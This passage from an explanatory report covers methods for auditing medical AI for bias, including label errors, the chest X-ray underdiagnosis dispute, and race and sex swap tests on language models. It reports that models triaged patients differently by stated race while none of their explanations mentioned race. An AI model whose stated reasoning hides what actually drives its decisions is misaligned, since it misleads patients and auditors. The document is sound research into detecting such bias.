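Pfohl and colleagues applied the method to US Census data rather than medical records, comparing racial and ethnic groups. When a model predicted whether people earned over $50,000, differences in the groups' other characteristics explained much of the variation in its performance. When a model predicted who had public health insurance, those differences generally did not explain the variation, and adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group. This suggests race and ethnicity were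 linked to public insurance in ways the other data did not capture.

The model may be at fault even when the weighted comparison explains the gap. In the example, the classifier may detect only 60% of older patients because its training data contained too few of them. Better training would then help group B most. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a poor model from a difficult task. Controlling for the score has a similar weakness, since a useless model that gave everyone the average risk of their group would pass.

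The method also needs comparable patients in both groups. Neural networks can recognize race from an X-ray, so the images of two racial groups may overlap very little in the features a network uses. If so, controlling for the image appears to explain any gap between the groups, whatever its cause. This limitation is serious because researchers have argued most about subgroup gaps in medical imaging.

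Bias can also go undetected when patients are missing from the data. If ill people in group B often fail to reach the hospital that supplies the data, a model can be calibrated for both groups in those data and still underestimate risk for group B outside the hospital. An auditor cannot detect this by comparing groups within the data without knowing how patients came to be missing from it.

### Mistakes in the recorded diagnoses

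Adjusting for case mix does not help if the diagnoses are wrong. In MIMIC-CXR, a program assigns the labels by applying fixed rules to radiologists' written reports. A radiologist checked 1,200 of the "no finding" labels for Zhang and colleagues and found only 64.1% of them correct. The labels were least accurate for the oldest patients. The sample included about 200 reports for each combination of sex and three ethnic categories, and accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups.

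The radiologist read the reports without seeing the X-rays, so this check could find the program's mistakes but not those of the doctors who wrote the reports. It also left out reports that the program had labeled as showing disease. Older patients' multiple illnesses may also have made their reports harder for both the radiologist and the program to classify.

Label errors on this scale can distort any comparison between subgroups. A perfect disease classifier would flag the 36% of these cases that do show disease, and an auditor who trusted the labels would count them all as false alarms. These apparent false alarms would be more common among the oldest patients, whose labels are the least accurate.

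To avoid relying on the labels, Zhang and colleagues compared the scores for 42,877 X-rays taken during hospital stays with outcomes recorded elsewhere. Obermeyer and colleagues had similarly compared a cost-based score with patients' illnesses. Calibration against the original labels did not differ significantly between groups. However, patients in the "Other" ethnic category died in hospital significantly more often than other patients with the same predicted chance of "no finding". Length of stay also differed between age groups with the same score. Neither result proves that the labels are biased, since patients can die or stay longer for reasons unrelated to the X-ray.

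Detecting bias in the labels requires evidence from outside them. Any measure computed on the labels uses only the patients' records, groups, scores and recorded diagnoses, which can be exactly the same whether a disease is rarer in group B or doctors have missed half of the cases there. More patients or a better statistic would therefore not help.

Biased labels can make a fair classifier look biased and a biased one look fair. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are ill. Doctors have recorded all 200 cases in group A but only 100 in group B. One classifier diagnoses every patient correctly, and the other reproduces the doctors' records.

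| | Always right | Reproduces the records |
|---|---|---|
| Measured sensitivity, A and B | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| Measured false positive rate, A and B | 0% and 11% | 0% and 0% |
| True sensitivity, A and B | 100% and 100% | 100% and 50% |

Measured against the records, the classifier that is always right violates equalized odds, while the one that misses half of the ill patients in group B satisfies it. The second classifier also does better on min-max fairness, because it has no measured errors in either group.

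### The dispute over underdiagnosis

Both case mix and label bias are at issue in a dispute about chest X-rays, which began with *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained neural networks separately on MIMIC-CXR, Stanford's CheXpert and a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and then on all three together, a total of 707,626 images. They measured the underdiagnosis rate, which is the share of patients labelled with a disease for whom the network predicted "no finding".

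In MIMIC-CXR, the only one of the three collections for which they had data on race and insurance, this rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and those with Medicaid. It was often higher still for patients in more than one of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. In CheXpert, the rate was also higher for women and younger patients. In the NIH collection, however, the rate was highest among men and patients over 80, perhaps because the test set had only 37 "no finding" images from patients that old.

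Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the networks selectively label underserved patients as healthy, rather than making random errors. Random noise would increase both missed disease and false alarms, but the groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. Doctors are known to underdiagnose some of the same groups, and the labels come from clinical records, so the networks might be amplifying an existing bias.

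Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argue in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the experiment cannot show this. On case mix, they object that groups with different ages and rates of disease will have different error rates when they share one threshold, as they did here. If a group contains more healthy people, a network will classify more of its members as healthy, both correctly and incorrectly, so missed disease goes up and false alarms go down. The same happens in the made-up population, where group B has the higher miss rate and the lower false positive rate.

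The recorded rates of the "no finding" label fit this explanation. In the version of MIMIC-CXR that Zhang and colleagues used, 63% of images of patients aged 18 to 40 had this label, compared with 23% for those aged 80 and over. The figures were 44% for Black patients and 35% for white patients, and 43% for women and 37% for men. In each comparison, the group with the higher share of "no finding" labels was also underdiagnosed more often. With standard training, Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and white patients in AUC or calibration error for this label.

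The ranking reverses if the measure is the false omission rate, which is the share of patients the networks cleared who were ill. That share was lower for women than for men, and lower for younger patients than for older ones. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues report this reversal and attribute it to the difference in prevalence.

Bernhardt and colleagues also object to the labels. The training and test images came from a random split of the same collections, so any bias in the training labels was also in the test labels. A network that had learned the bias might therefore show no gap, while a fair network would show one because it recognized disease that doctors had overlooked. Reading a gap as underdiagnosis assumes that the test labels are right, but then the training labels would be right too, and the network could not have learned the bias from them.

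This shows that a gap measured on such labels is weak evidence of bias, but it does not explain the gap that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found. If labels miss disease in one group, a fair network would appear to produce more false positives in that group, as the always-correct classifier did, but the networks in their study produced fewer. Case mix could cause that pattern, and so could a network that had learned to associate certain groups with less disease.

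Bernhardt and colleagues do not say that the networks are fair, but they want researchers to identify the cause of subgroup differences because the remedy depends on it. Developers can correct for age and prevalence by resampling or reweighting the training data, or by adjusting thresholds. If the labels are wrong more often in one group, relabeling the images is the most effective remedy and perhaps the only one.

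Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) published a second critique in *Nature Medicine* the same year, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. Their objection was confounding, and the journal published a reply to both critiques. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already addressed several of the disputed points in the original article. They acknowledged that the labels are not an unbiased truth and called for audits of automatic labeling in different groups. They also argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when prevalence differs, because a missed diagnosis harms the patient whatever the statistical cause.

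They are skeptical of separate thresholds for each group, which could remove such gaps. Small combined subgroups have too little data to set a threshold reliably, the number of thresholds multiplies with every added attribute, and racial categories have unclear boundaries. Equalizing both kinds of error may also require deliberately making the network worse for some patients.

The two sides are therefore partly answering different questions. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues ask who would be harmed if a hospital used the network with one threshold. For that question, a gap matters whatever its cause, provided the labels are roughly right. Bernhardt and colleagues ask whether the network treats patients with similar images differently, which unequal error rates do not show. The case-mix reply is also weaker if doctors overlook disease in Black patients. More of these patients will then have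 a "no finding" label, so the difference in recorded prevalence may itself result from underdiagnosis.

Three of the critics later tested the case-mix explanation. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the Boston and Stanford collections and resampled the test images so that the racial groups were the same size and had similar ages and rates of disease. The table shows the share of patients whom the networks wrongly cleared of all disease, and the share of patients with fluid around the lungs in whom the networks missed it.

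| Error | White, original | Black, original | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly cleared, Boston | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Wrongly cleared, Stanford | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Fluid missed, Boston | 16% | 21% | 15% | 20% |
| Fluid missed, Stanford | 23% | 29% | 22% | 28% |

For the label at the center of the dispute, resampling removed most of the gap in wrongly cleared patients, which supports the case-mix explanation. Resampling did not reduce the gap for fluid around the lungs, which the networks still missed more often in Black patients at both hospitals. Something other than race balance, age and recorded prevalence must explain that gap.

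Glocker and colleagues also tested each network on the other hospital's images. A network trained at Stanford wrongly cleared 25% of ill Black patients and 19% of ill white patients in Boston, the same rates as the network trained there. They take this as a sign that the gap comes from the composition of the test set rather than from the training. But the same program labeled both collections, so both networks could have learned the same mistakes. Resampling also relies on these labels, because it matches the groups on recorded disease.

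Better labels allow a more direct test. CheXzero is a model trained on X-rays and their written reports, without disease labels. Yang and colleagues compared its readings of 666 Stanford images, which radiologists had labeled, with those of three other radiologists. For three findings, including fluid around the lungs, CheXzero's miss rates differed more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' did. Because the model and the radiologists read the same images, case mix alone is less likely to explain the larger gaps, although some of the difference could come from where each drew the line between normal and abnormal.

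The weakness of this test is its small sample. Black patients make up about 5% of the Stanford collection, so 666 images would include about 36 from Black patients, and even fewer from Black women with any one finding. The reported *p*-values, some below 10⁻²⁰⁰, are too extreme for so few people and probably result from treating resamples of the same patients as independent evidence.

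## Detecting bias by changing a patient's race or sex

A demographic swap test runs a system twice on the same case, changing only the patient's stated race or sex. This avoids a problem with comparing subgroups, whose patients may also differ in age, illness and much else. Researchers use the test mostly on large language models, which take the case as text. They might write "a 47-year-old Black male" in one version and "a 47-year-old White male" in the other, keep every other word the same, and check whether the answer changes. The flip rate is the share of cases in which it changes.

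### A changed word and a changed cause

Swapping the word for a patient's race leaves the rest of the record unchanged, whereas counterfactual fairness also involves changing everything in the record that race has affected. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Instability Floors* that a swap therefore tests whether a system responds to a piece of text and is not a causal counterfactual.

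The two tests can give opposite results. In the pollution example, exposure is *X* = *U* + 2*A*, where *U* is the part of exposure that group membership does not affect. The table shows the predicted risk for a patient in group 1 with an exposure of 4, using one score based on *X* and another based on *U*.

| Score | Actual patient | Only the group label changed | Full counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
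| 0.05 + 0.05*X* | 25% | 25% | 15% |
| 0.05 + 0.05*U* | 15% | 25% | 15% |

The first score passes the swap test because it doesn't use the group label, yet it is counterfactually unfair. The second is counterfactually fair but fails the test because it uses the label to calculate *U*. Changing the label while keeping the exposure at 4 raises *U* from 2 to 4.

A swap test is closer to a check on unawareness than on counterfactual fairness, since it shows whether a system behaves as if it had not been given the patient's race. That question is narrower, but an auditor can answer it without a causal model or a theory of how the patient's life would have differed.

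The auditor still has to decide how to convey race or sex. A name is more realistic than a label, but it may also suggest age or income. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an audit that uses two names for each group, so that the effect of a particular name is not mistaken for an effect of race. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, replaces "Keisha" with "Aaliyah" as a control. Race and sex stay the same, so any change in the answer must have another cause.

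### Nine models and 1.7 million answers

Omar, Soffer and colleagues published a swap test of nine language models in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave the models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations on triage, testing, treatment and mental health evaluation, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* TechTarget reports that half of the cases were real and half synthetic. Thirty-one versions of each case labeled the patient with an identity, such as Black, unhoused or high-income, and the remaining version was an unlabeled control. The researchers compared the answers with physicians' judgments and with each model's answer to the control, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025).

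The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations more often for patients labeled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and were more likely to recommend no further testing for low-income patients.

The models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as a baseline that two sources define differently. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* gives the baseline as what was clinically indicated, while *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* gives it as the rate for other groups. Only the first comparison would show that the recommendations were excessive rather than just unequal. The second source also reports that the overall patterns appeared in all nine models and remained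 statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that changing the instructions in the prompt reduced bias in 67% of cases for one model, GPT-4o. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on the newer GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o, and apparently worse results on several measures.

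### Answers that change anyway

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an answer can change even when the case doesn't. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a model ten times on each of 16 invented cases, with the patient's description unchanged, and recorded six yes-or-no decisions. Two runs of the same case disagreed in 8.7% of comparisons. The researchers call this disagreement rate the instability floor. It was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no criteria. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. If an auditor changes a patient's race and finds a flip rate of 8%, this randomness may account for all of it.

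A flip rate close to the floor does not prove fairness either. For a yes-or-no decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

expected flip rate = average floor of the two versions + *δ*²,

where *δ* is the difference that the swap makes to the probability of a "yes". Suppose a model recommends admission with a probability of 20% for the White version of a case and 30% for the Black version. The floors are 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% and 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%, which average 37%. The swap adds only 0.1² = 1 point, so the flip rate is 38%, and few auditors would notice the difference. But among 1,000 such cases, about 240 would have only the Black version admitted and 140 only the White version. Counting flips in each direction reveals the effect, and one run per version is enough. Opposite effects in different cases can still cancel out.

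Harmless changes in wording also change models' answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 written medical cases, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed 14.1%. They then used paraphrases as the baseline to reanalyze an earlier study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, while chance alone would produce about six at the 5% level. The method can detect real bias, since it found a clear effect of gender when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

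These results weaken any audit that reports only a flip rate. They weaken the findings of Omar, Soffer and colleagues less, because that team also ran 100 cases five times and found no significant differences between repetitions. Random variation would not push nine models in the same direction, and a change of wording alone seems unlikely to increase mental health referrals sixfold.

### Teams of models in emergency triage

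In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether models correct one another's bias when they discuss a case. They used 120 cases from MIMIC-IV-ED, a collection of emergency department records, and built each team from five copies of one model. The copies first answered separately, then had two rounds in which they read some of the other copies' answers and could revise their own. A final step combined the five answers into one decision. They tried five models and four team structures, in which each copy read all the others, its two neighbors in a ring, the one before it in a chain, or a central hub. They ran each of the 20 combinations three times.

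The main outcome was the triage level, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The table shows how often the first answers, before any discussion, differed between the Black and White versions of a case. Each model has 1,440 paired readings, and each reading is the median of the five copies' answers.

| Model | Triage level changed | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 |
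| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 |
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 |

Flip rates of this size fall within the range of the instability floors, so they are weak evidence of bias. The direction of the flips is much better evidence, because random changes would favor each version about equally often.

After discussion, the teams' final decisions were still more urgent on average for the Black version in 57 of the 60 runs, and the average gap was zero in the other three. All the runs used the same 120 cases, so their results are not independent, but no model or team structure reversed the direction of the gap.

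The average gap was small, between 0.019 and 0.069 of a triage level across the 20 combinations. In the combination with the largest gap, the team gave the Black version more urgent triage than the White version in 35 of about 360 pairs, and less urgent triage in 10. The teams' average error against the triage levels in the hospital's records was between 0.7 and 1.0 levels, more than ten times the gap.

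Comparing accuracy would have missed the pattern. In the 60 cases with a reference triage level, the average error for the two versions differed by at most 0.044 levels in any combination. Suppose two patients both belong at level 3. A model puts the first at level 4 in the White version and 3 in the Black version, and the second at level 3 in the White version and 2 in the Black version. Each version has one correct answer and one error of one level, so accuracy is equal, even though the model rates the Black version as more urgent both times.

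It is less clear who is harmed. Wang and colleagues argue that needlessly urgent triage takes scarce staff time and exposes patients to unnecessary tests. But most of the models tended to underestimate urgency, and four of the five gave answers for the Black version that were slightly closer to the reference. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes the general point that a changed answer does not show which answer is clinically correct. The teams also gave the Hispanic version more urgent triage than the White one in 19 of the 20 combinations, and the Asian version in 18, so the word "White" may lower the urgency as much as the word "Black" raises it.

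Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the bias. When Wang and colleagues had two of the models explain their answers, the final triage level differed in 62 of 720 pairs. None of the 1,983 explanations for those decisions mentioned race.

### What reduced the gap

Wang and colleagues tried to correct the final step by telling the model that combined the answers to ignore race and, in another experiment, by removing race from the text it read. Each change moved the gap by at most about 0.02 levels, and sometimes widened it. The changes had almost no effect because the five answers being combined already differed between the versions. Asking every copy to set stereotypes aside widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. For Phi-4, the average gap grew from 0.033 to 0.078.

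Withholding the patient's race from every copy removes the gap, because the two versions are then the same text. In teams where every copy read all the others, withholding race changed the average error by less than 0.04 levels. Averaging a team's decisions across the different versions also removes the gap.

Wang and colleagues prefer a third remedy, which gives each of the five copies a different version of the patient (White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or unlabeled) and lets them discuss the case. When every copy read all the others, the final difference between the copies with the Black and White versions was 67% to 94% smaller than the ordinary team's gap. In the chain, where the five views are never combined, it grew in three of the five models. These figures measure disagreement within a team that makes only one decision per patient, so they can't be compared directly with a gap between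 two decisions. Leaving race out is simpler when it is clinically irrelevant, but the mixed team might still help when other details in the text reveal race.

### Edited X-rays

An X-ray contains no word to swap, so the auditor needs a program that redraws it. In *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. A neural network compresses the X-ray into a set of numbers.
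2. A second network shifts these numbers so that they carry as little information as possible about the patient's race.
3. A diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, uses the numbers to generate an Asian, a Black and a white version of the X-ray.
4. The classifier reads all the versions, and a statistical test checks whether its predictions depend on race.

They first tried the test on artificial data, where they could calculate the true effect of changing the attribute. Among 1,000 classifiers, it detected 96.1% of the biased ones and raised a false alarm for 22.0% of the nearly unbiased ones. They then trained 100 classifiers on each of two X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, to recognize five findings, including fluid around the lungs. The detection rate was 96.3% on CheXpert and 95.7% on MIMIC-CXR, with false alarm rates of 15.3% and 14.7%.

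Some of the alarms counted as false were correct, because a classifier was labelled nearly unbiased even if race affected its predictions in up to 20% of cases. A more serious problem is that nobody knows the true counterfactual for a real X-ray, so Ma and colleagues sorted the real classifiers into biased and unbiased with a measure that relies on their own image generator. The results on real X-rays therefore partly test the method against itself.

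A network trained to recognize race classified 89% to 94% of the edited images as the intended race. Another network could barely tell edited images from real ones (AUC 0.51 to 0.58), but this comparison used only healthy patients, so it does not show that the editing preserves signs of disease.

Editing errors can make an unbiased classifier appear biased. Suppose a classifier does not use race, but the generator blurs the fluid around the lungs whenever it produces a Black version of a patient's image. The classifier will miss the fluid in those images, and the test will wrongly indicate racial bias. Comparing generated versions with one another, as Ma and colleagues do, cancels errors that affect every version equally, but it does not cancel this error because only the Black version is blurred.

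Errors can also hide an effect. If the classifier detects race from a feature that the generator leaves unchanged, its predictions stay the same and it passes the test, much as the test on celebrity photographs missed a reliance on hair length. Ma and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of failure and advise having radiologists inspect the edited images.

Even a flawless generator needs a rule for what else to change when it edits a patient's race or sex. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish three rules. The generator can hold every other characteristic fixed, change whatever tends to accompany the new value in the data, or change only what the attribute causes. If the Black patients in a collection are younger on average, the second rule may also make the edited patient look younger. A classifier that properly takes age into account would then seem biased by race. Only the third rule matches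 counterfactual fairness, and it requires a causal diagram.

### Changes with a medical reason

A swap test can also wrongly flag a system that is right to change its answer. The 2021 kidney equation, for example, fails a swap test for sex because it adjusts for the difference in average muscle mass between men and women. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost points on an automatic bias score for citing a patient's African descent as evidence for a particular kidney disease, although the reasoning was clinically appropriate. A swap test that changed the patient's ancestry could wrongly flag the same reasoning.

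The remedy is to decide in advance which changes would be legitimate. For each attribute and decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues list the direction in which a difference would be clinically defensible, and they exclude those combinations from claims of bias. To test for sex bias, Wang and colleagues selected 118 cases in which the patient's sex should make no difference. Both approaches depend on medical judgment, which can be wrong. Before 2021, for example, many kidney specialists would have considered it legitimate for a patient's estimated GFR to change when the patient's race was changed.

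### Bias that a swap cannot reach

Changing the race or sex in a patient's record leaves the rest of the record as it was, including any unfairness already in it. If a device reads too high for the patient's group, the patient's reading is still too high after the change. If poor access to care has left the patient with fewer specialist visits, the change does not add the missing visits. The commercial program that predicted patients' costs did not use race, so an auditor would have had no race input to change.

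Swapping a patient's sex can detect only some of the bias a model learns from biased labels. If doctors have overlooked a disease in women, a model trained on their records may learn to lower its estimate whenever the text includes the word "female". A swap will reveal this change, but the change will look the same as a correct adjustment for a disease that really is rarer in women. If the model has instead learned to discount symptoms that are typical of women, the swap may find nothing.

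| Fault | Swap test | Subgroup comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The model responds to the word "Black" | Finds it | Can miss it if accuracy is equal |
| The model learned from too few patients in one group | Usually misses it | Finds it if the test includes enough patients |
| A device reads too high for one group | Misses it | Finds it if the diagnosis comes from another test |
| The model predicts cost instead of illness | Misses it | Finds it if the auditor measures illness |
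| Doctors overlooked disease in one group | Finds it only if the model responds to the stated group | Needs evidence from outside the records |

The swap test has practical advantages where it applies. Both versions describe the same patient, so case mix cannot explain a difference in the classifier's output, and the test needs no recorded diagnoses. Wang and colleagues found a consistent pattern with 120 cases, whereas a subgroup comparison may need more than a thousand ill patients from each group. An auditor can also test combinations of race, sex and age that rarely occur in the data.

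But swapping a patient's race or sex cannot show how well a system diagnoses real patients from each group. An auditor would have to test Face2Gene on African patients to discover its low accuracy for them.

Using both tests helps locate a fault. If a model misses more disease in Black patients but swapping the stated race doesn't change its answers, the auditor should look for the cause in the measurements, the training data or the labels. If the swap does change the answers and no medical reason explains it, the developer can remove race from the text and check whether accuracy drops in any group.
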